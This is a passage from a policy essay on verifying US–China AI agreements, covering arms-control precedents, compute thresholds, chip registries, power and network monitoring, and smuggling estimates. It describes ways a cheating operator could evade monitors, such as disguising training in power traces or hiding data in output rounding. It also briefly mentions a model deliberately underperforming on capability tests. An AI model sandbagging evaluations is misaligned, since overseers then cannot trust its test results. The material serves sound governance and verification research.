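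Specialists from Soviet and American weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They planned one explosion at each country's test site, with both teams measuring both blasts. Technicians from the two countries worked together in Nevada from April 1988, and the tests followed in August and September. The White House said in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) that the results had shown CORRTEX, the measurement method it had wanted all along, to be effective and unintrusive. Its judgment was hardly neutral, but Soviet scientists had seen the same results for themselves. The two governments agreed on inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

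The Joint Verification Experiment shows that rivals can develop an inspection method together before they agree on how to use it. It also let them learn what the method would expose. But an experiment can't determine how much remaining doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a full test ban had long argued that a state could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but people disagreed about whether a state could do it undetected.

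The United States had helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety much earlier. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Other accounts say it shared general concepts, which would make this a weaker precedent for sharing technology. The United States had reason to help because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how to build a better bomb.

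AI safety methods may be harder to share so selectively, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) therefore suggests that sharing procedures for managing risk or reporting accidents may be safer than sharing technical methods. It also argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation easier later. Sharing the locks served the giver's own interests, so it is weak evidence about whether rivals would accept limits on their own programmes.

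### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, so it sacrificed little by joining.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme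 in 1992.

Inspectors would have faced a severe version of the trade-off. As Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. Later talks on adding inspections failed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The convention may well restrain governments that have little interest in biological weapons, but the Soviet case shows that it offers little protection against one that wants them badly.

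The United States survived Soviet deception because its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. A state that kept an AI agreement while its rival secretly broke it and gained a lead might have no such protection, so it would need far more trust in its rival before signing a ban without inspections.

### Trade limits and technology denial

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and were destroying the ozone layer. A fairly small number of companies, mostly in rich countries, made most of the supply. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members and, later, stop exporting to them, so each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply. China joined the following year, and eventually every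 member of the United Nations did.

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for a club that controls access to chips, such as the one O'Keefe proposes. But the leading CFC makers could expect to profit from selling substitutes, and no government thought that secretly producing refrigerants would let it dominate its rivals. Cheating also left evidence in the atmosphere, where a secret training run leaves no comparable trace. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

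During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited trade to weaken their rivals and did not offer to lift the limits if those rivals joined an agreement. From 1949 to 1994 they used an informal committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, China. In 1987 American politicians were furious to learn that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. That December, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

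Export controls and arms control can therefore coexist, even during an angry dispute about the export controls. But the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, and CoCom's controls didn't set how many each side could keep. A compute agreement would cover the same chips that Washington is trying to keep from China, so Beijing might reasonably suspect that inspectors counting its chips were also looking for smuggled ones.

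### What five chosen cases can show about AI

Each of these five cases illustrates a particular lesson, and a pessimist could pick others, such as the Soviet Union's rejection in 1946 of an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Five cases can prove that a kind of cooperation is possible, or that a kind of agreement can fail, but they can't show how often either happens. The studies of the trade-off are better evidence of how often because they include failed talks, though they also depend on judgements about what leaders feared.

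The Cold War cases also aren't independent of one another. They involve the same two rivals, and the missile treaty and the joint nuclear tests both came within four years of Gorbachev taking power. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that leadership changes and unrest can themselves make arms control possible. If she is right, a good inspection method may go unused until politics changes, which is a reason to prepare one early. But the 1974 treaty took 16 years to come into force, and an AI agreement that took as long could be obsolete before it took effect.

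Nuclear and AI rivalries also differ in what each side thinks it can win. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on accepting that neither superpower could escape destruction in a war. A government that expects a decisive lead in AI, by contrast, has little reason to warn its rival of what it is building. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power.

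The Cold War cases are least helpful on supply chains because the superpowers traded little with each other, and neither relied on the other's allies for parts for its main weapons. Of the five cases, only the Montreal Protocol used dependence on trade to bring countries into an agreement, and the product it covered gave nobody a military advantage.

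## Engineering studies: how limits on AI development could be checked

Inspectors would have to look for evidence of a secret training run in the data centre, because the run leaves nothing in the atmosphere for another country to measure. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to carry out training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and the operator of a large data centre said that none had taken place there. Two long reports examine how inspectors could test such a statement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) grades dozens of methods by feasibility and development time, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on methods that would keep models, data and code confidential.

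Limits of this kind are called compute thresholds, and governments have already used them in domestic regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

### What a forbidden run would need

Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of its top speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips needed is then

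10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

A site with 32,000 such chips is a large industrial plant. But a violator could avoid needing one by using 5,000 chips for 19 months, or by linking seven sites of 5,000 chips each for 90 days if the connections between them were good enough. The total is also small compared with the number of chips countries own. In a country with a million of these chips, inspectors could account for 96% of the chips' time and still miss a complete forbidden run in the other 4%.

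Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, the inspectors confirm as much of the declaration as they can, and both then ask whether the unconfirmed remainder is large enough for a violation. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as the operator described it?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
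3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the country have AI chips that it hasn't declared?

A cheater will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation under three of the questions and a 30% chance under the fourth, the whole system has only about a 30% chance of catching a cheater. Using several independent methods on the same question raises the chance of detection. Three methods, each with a 13% chance of catching a cheater, would together have a 34% chance, slightly more than was needed for deterrence in Gan's example.

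Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers: security features built into chips, taps on the network, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Inspectors could in principle use any one of them to answer all four questions. Finding undeclared chips depends mostly on tracking them from the factory, so the methods below are mainly for sites that inspectors already know about.

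### Declaring the site and counting the chips

The operator first registers how many AI chips it has, of what type and where. Inspectors visit, compare the chips' identifiers with the register, and install cameras so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think a government could set up the register and the counting in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. According to work it cites, more demanding audits, with visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

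Inspectors can't limit themselves to the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Google's and Meta's AI laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Leaving out small data centres would save a lot of work, but developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to include sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

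Counting chips shows how much computing a site could do, but not how the chips were used. The crudest solution is to switch them off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever inspectors couldn't otherwise be confident that a site was obeying the rules, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This requires no new technology, but it stops the chips from doing useful work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight verification proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include the method described next, which lets the chips keep working.

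### Re-running samples of declared work

Repeating a training run on a second computer, with the same starting model and code and the same data in the same order, should produce nearly the same trained model. An operator could keep a full transcript of each run, including the model's state at regular intervals. Inspectors would then pick a stretch between two saved states, repeat it in a separate data centre and compare the result with the operator's.

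They would need to repeat only a small sample. If 1% of jobs break the rule and the inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The number of records that must be checked depends on the share that are false, not on the total number of records. If 0.1% are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for its own scheme.

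This works only if inspectors sample hours of chip time rather than individual jobs. One very large forbidden run might be a single entry among 10,000 declared jobs, and 300 checks of randomly chosen jobs would then find it only 3% of the time. At a site with 320,000 chips, a run that used a tenth of them for 90 days would take up about 2.5% of the year's chip-hours, and 300 checks of randomly chosen chip-hours would catch it more than 99.9% of the time. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, and 1% of records are false as in the original example, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.

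Recognising false records is the harder problem. Different machines can round the same calculation differently, so inspectors have to accept small mismatches, and a cheating operator can try to keep false records within that margin. An operator might also invent records of a run that never happened to hide what the chips were really doing. Even honest records may contain discrepancies, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. If a run declared at 10^25 operations used 1.5 × 10^25, inspectors would have to decide whether the difference had an innocent explanation.

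The second data centre is also a problem, because the transcript contains a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors supply and secure the computers while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building, so that little more than "pass" or "fail" gets out. No one has yet built such a centre for use between rivals. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop.

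### Limiting and recording network traffic

Training a large model on many chips requires constant communication between them, because groups of chips work on different data and must keep combining their adjustments to the model. Answering users' questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside it.

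A rough calculation shows why this might work. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each adjustment takes two bytes, a pod has to send about 2 terabytes each time it shares a full set of adjustments. If each chip produces 2,000 fragments of text a second, at four bytes each, the pod needs to send only about 1 megabyte of text a second. At that speed, sharing one set of adjustments would take more than three weeks.

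Inspectors could confirm the limit by inspecting the cables and monitoring them on camera, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something quickly, and expect it to take less than a year with existing equipment. Its main weakness is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication. A limit strict enough to prevent this might also block permitted uses that send more data, such as generating video.

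Cankaya and colleagues propose recording traffic instead of restricting it, using a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data, the device would compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that it came from declared work. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hash.

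Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so each side gets its own copy of what the device sends and can check it. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can use them to hide a message.

The device would make it difficult to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the work itself. The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers, where an operator can hide information in small variations that look like ordinary rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per fragment of text. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 fragments a second would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, and methods that make answers exactly repeatable could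 reduce the leak. Faking hardware failures to send signals would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

So far the device exists as a design and a software simulation. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps between the chips inside a data centre would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues say the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

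### Measuring electricity

Sensors are the only technical layer with a substantial set of new experiments from 2026. A sensor clipped to a power cable is attractive because the operator's software can't falsify its readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current to one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training from ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it.

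They then disguised the training in four ways. To test each disguise, they first trained the software on the others. The software detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes small training updates with ordinary use, only 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

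A detector that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. To avoid this, Scher and Thiergart had suggested recording what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and investigating anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea on the same type of chip. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, disguised or not, though it had been given no examples of training beforehand. In a continuous test it found all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

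The recordings of permitted work were the weak point. If inspectors left out a permitted activity, the monitor usually sounded almost constantly whenever that activity ran, so they could at least tell that something was wrong. But when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembled permitted work. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor.

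One power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than making and installing sensors for millions of individual chips. It might still detect large training runs, because thousands of chips compute intensively and then pause to communicate about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, and it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The most effective of eight disguises, which greatly varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way.

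That disguise also made the training less effective. In small-scale tests, the operator needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If the same were true of large runs, matching a 10^26 run in 90 days would take between 62,000 and 118,000 chips instead of 32,000. However, the power readings did not come from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

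Electricity use is a poor guide to how much computation took place. The energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A few operations that use a lot of energy can therefore draw the same power as many that use little. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They express the hidden work that a power reading can't rule out as a fraction of the most work the chips could have done in the declared type of arithmetic. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. In the worst case it was 1.16, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. One cheating schedule they tried hid at least 0.41 of that maximum.

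The fraction fell to 0.059 under the tightest extra restrictions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the same conditions. With the chips used in the earlier calculation, a site of about 218,000 chips could still hide 10^26 operations in 90 days, compared with a site of 31,000 chips at a fraction of 0.41. Power readings are therefore much more useful alongside re-running than alone.

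### Matching the tested model to the one in use

Some agreements would set rules based on what a model can do. For instance, they could require a test before release to check that the model doesn't help users develop biological weapons. A developer could cheat by submitting a harmless model for the test and releasing a different one.

Inspectors could use hashes to check that the model the public uses is the one that was tested. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, runs only software that both sides have approved and hides its data from both. During the test, it computes a hash of the model and signs it with a secret key. Later, the chips serving the public do the same. If the two hashes match, the model is the same. Inspectors could also re-run part of the training to link the tested model to a declared training run.

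The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used early versions of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues. The parties to that pilot wanted it to succeed, but a government holding the chips could attack them physically, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on small budgets. Scher and Thiergart estimated that making the matching ready for use would take one to four years.

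A hash also changes completely after even a trivial update, and developers often adjust a model between testing and release. They would have to test again each time or keep a secure record of every change. A match also doesn't prove that the test was good. A developer, or the model itself, might deliberately hold down the results, and testers may not know how to bring out everything a model can do. Scher and Thiergart consider this a long-term scientific problem, and matching the models a narrower engineering one.

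### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. If a government told only 20 people, the chance would be 18%. It could be even lower, since the government would choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely.

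Whistleblower programmes try to make each person more likely to report violations. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's claims to inspectors, so they would know if one was false. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteeing whistleblowers asylum. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers, keeping to agreed subjects to protect other secrets.

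Both methods have been used in other fields, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set them up within a year. How well they would work in an authoritarian state is uncertain. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons for 14 years before a senior scientist defected. AI projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research, though people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

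Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Satellites can spot new data centres and power plants, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that pictures could show whether a building held AI chips. Agencies can also intercept messages, recruit insiders, follow the movements of leading specialists or look for signs that a country is using a better model than it has admitted. A model used only for AI research or hacking might leave few such signs. A government that learned of a violation from a spy might be unable to prove it to others without exposing the spy.

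### What inspectors could use now

The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, unless another source is named. They are for a serious government effort and are counted from when that effort begins.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and on-site counting | Usable now | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between pods of chips | Proposed, using existing equipment | Under 1 year |
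| Recording all outside traffic | Design and software simulation | A small team for a few months, for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Re-running declared work | Research methods; no trusted data centre | 1 to 5 years |
| Comparing power use with permitted work | Prototype tested on one chip | Under 2 years |
| One power meter per building | Simulation | No estimate |
| Matching tested and deployed models | Early pilots between willing partners | 1 to 4 years |
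| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Established in other fields | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | In use for other purposes | Under 1 year |

If the United States and China wanted an agreement in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, cable limits and people. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who can read all the code doesn't need a sensor to infer what it does. But this access worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because the code is what a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but most of those answers are still theoretical.

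### When size is a poor sign of capability

Even perfect inspection would show only that a training run was small, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compared models of different ages on a single scale and estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 32,000 chips and 90 days today would take about 5,400 chips in the same 90 days next year, and 900 the year after.

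Recent models suggest that a training limit of 10^26 operations is already too high to restrain leading developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. An agreement with that limit would have allowed most of a leading American developer's releases that year, even if inspectors had checked compliance accurately.

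A limit on training also does not cover the compute that a model uses afterwards. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute on each one. Two countries could therefore obey the same training limit and end up with very different capabilities if one had many more chips to run its models.

Lowering the limit each year would keep up with better algorithms but bring many more sites and models under inspection. Even a fixed limit covers more models over time as chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. If the limit fell sixfold a year, within two years it would apply to clusters small enough for many universities and ordinary companies to own.

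Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators update the limits and use them alongside other measures. Regulators would use the size of a training run to choose which models to examine, not to decide whether a model was safe. This is a good answer for domestic regulation, where a regulator can demand to test a model that worries it. Between rival states, each extra test needs the other side's consent, and each revision of the limits could reopen the whole negotiation.

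Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities spread to smaller developers. If this preparation took longer than expected, states could also restrict chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, at considerable cost. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check limits on the research itself. Such limits would address the cause of the problem more directly, but research ideas are much easier to hide than 32,000 chips.

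Compute still matters because a developer with a good algorithm can usually get a better model by using more compute. Anthropic calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit well below 10^26 operations would probably slow the leading developers for a time. But with a limit of 10^25, inspectors would be looking for 3,200 chips instead of 32,000, so they would have to account for the chips' time ten times as precisely.

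Some methods would also remain more useful than others if the rule changed. Cable limits and power signatures depend on how developers train models today, and they reveal little about what a model can do. Re-running declared work and checking that deployed models are the ones that were tested would still be useful if governments replaced a limit on size with rules about training data, safety tests or capability. These two methods are also among those that will take longest to prepare.

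## Engineering studies: what the concentrated chip supply makes it possible to track

Inspectors can re-run work or measure power only at data centres they know about, and a cheating government could put 32,000 chips in a building it never declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the other side could reliably find such a building. They recommend tracking the chips instead, because a secret project would still need them even if it avoided using a conspicuous data centre.

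### A registry from factory to data centre

Most advanced AI chips pass through a few factories, chiefly TSMC's, so they are far easier to count there than after they have spread to owners all over the world.

A registry could begin at the foundry, where monitors would count the wafers and the working processors on them. The packaging plant would give each finished chip a serial number and a secret digital key. Sales records from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would provide a cross-check, because a plant that hid 10,000 AI chips would also have to explain where their memory had gone. Every later owner would report when a chip arrived, moved or broke. Inspectors would check these reports on site and watch the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could write off a working one as scrap.

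The number of hidden chips is then

hidden = made − registered − destroyed

Suppose factories make 5 million chips, the registry lists 4.95 million and inspectors see 20,000 destroyed. The missing 30,000 are almost enough for the forbidden training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. But a 1% error in the factory count would be 50,000 chips, so the subtraction is useful only if that count is nearly exact. Estimates from outside the factories can easily be wrong by tens of per cent. Serial numbers help because they let inspectors look for particular missing chips instead of relying on the difference between two large totals.

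Owners of chips sold before the registry opens would have to declare them and admit inspectors, because those chips would still be enough for hundreds of forbidden runs even as their share of the world's compute shrinks. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate and no chips wear out, today's chips will make up 40% of the world's compute in a year and 16% in two years.

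Countries that import chips would have to help too. In March 2025, Fortune reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Scher and Thiergart note that a registry needs help from fewer governments if chips are kept in fewer countries, for instance through export controls.

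### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses a landmark, which is a server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a request over the internet, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in an optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

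distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be just across the border in Malaysia, that result rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away and would take at least 20 milliseconds. To rule out China from a landmark in Bangkok, the limit would have to be about 8 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only a little over 800 km away.

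Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the formula suggests. An owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. Radio links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so against a determined government the 10-millisecond limit means 1,500 km. A fast answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

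Scher and Thiergart explain that the main weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracted it could load it into an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in China. Without the key, the computer in Malaysia would have to forward the question to China, and the delay would reveal that the chip was not in Malaysia. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. Inspectors would then know that a registered chip had stopped responding, but not whether someone had stolen it, switched it off or broken it.

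The method is cheap. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the necessary software update might cost Nvidia less than $1 million, and that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or up to about $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia H100s used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks, which would cost even less.

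Delay checks work better for export controls than for an agreement on training. An exporter mostly wants to know whether a chip is in China. Under an agreement, both countries would legally hold large numbers of chips, and inspectors would need to know whether a given chip was in its declared data centre or in a secret one 50 km away. They would need a landmark very close to the declared site and a round trip of less than half a millisecond.

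### Chips that report or limit their own use

A delay check is one of the simpler hardware-enabled mechanisms. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a more ambitious design that puts a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

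Many AI chips already have some of the components, such as trusted execution environments and secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Alphabet reportedly tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But in 2025 Baker and colleagues described many of the technologies needed for verification as unbuilt or not stress-tested. The safeguards in today's chips mostly protect cooperative customers from thieves, and would be much weaker against a government that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

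The largest tracking system with published figures is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the system. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay. Even if all were recent models, 100,000 chips would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Customers also have to install the software themselves, which a smuggler would not do.

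### How many chips have gone missing

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and argued in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone.

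Senators also pressed Huang for numbers. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the number of diverted chips the most important fact the hearings could have established, but writes that Huang "could not, or would not" give it. Outsiders therefore have to estimate it from indirect evidence.

The most detailed study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers this figure for allegations that may be wrong and raises it for undetected smuggling, assuming investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells. Dealers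 are fairly easy to find because China doesn't ban the trade.

An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) also used market evidence. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, whose total stock implied around 100,000 H100s.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
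| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Compute smuggled by the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100 equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | The same | 700,000 H100 equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | The same | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between these results is weaker support than it seems because Epoch borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS. Customs records provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to mislead Malaysian officials than Chinese ones. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics can also disagree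 for innocent reasons.

The missing chips in Epoch's central estimate would be enough for about 20 forbidden training runs at once, and the difference between its low and high estimates would be enough for about 40. A government relying on such estimates could not tell whether its rival was complying with a training limit. But these chips went missing when nobody was systematically tracking them. Their loss shows how badly the present system works, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a registry would work.

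Even an audit can leave it uncertain where chips are, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

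Another of Grunewald's examples might have drawn suspicion sooner if there had been a registry. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

### Why a buyer may fear a tracked chip

In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export controls. Members of Congress were then proposing location tracking for chips, and Transformer reports that this appeared to have fuelled Chinese concern. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors, which would let someone secretly disable or access them.

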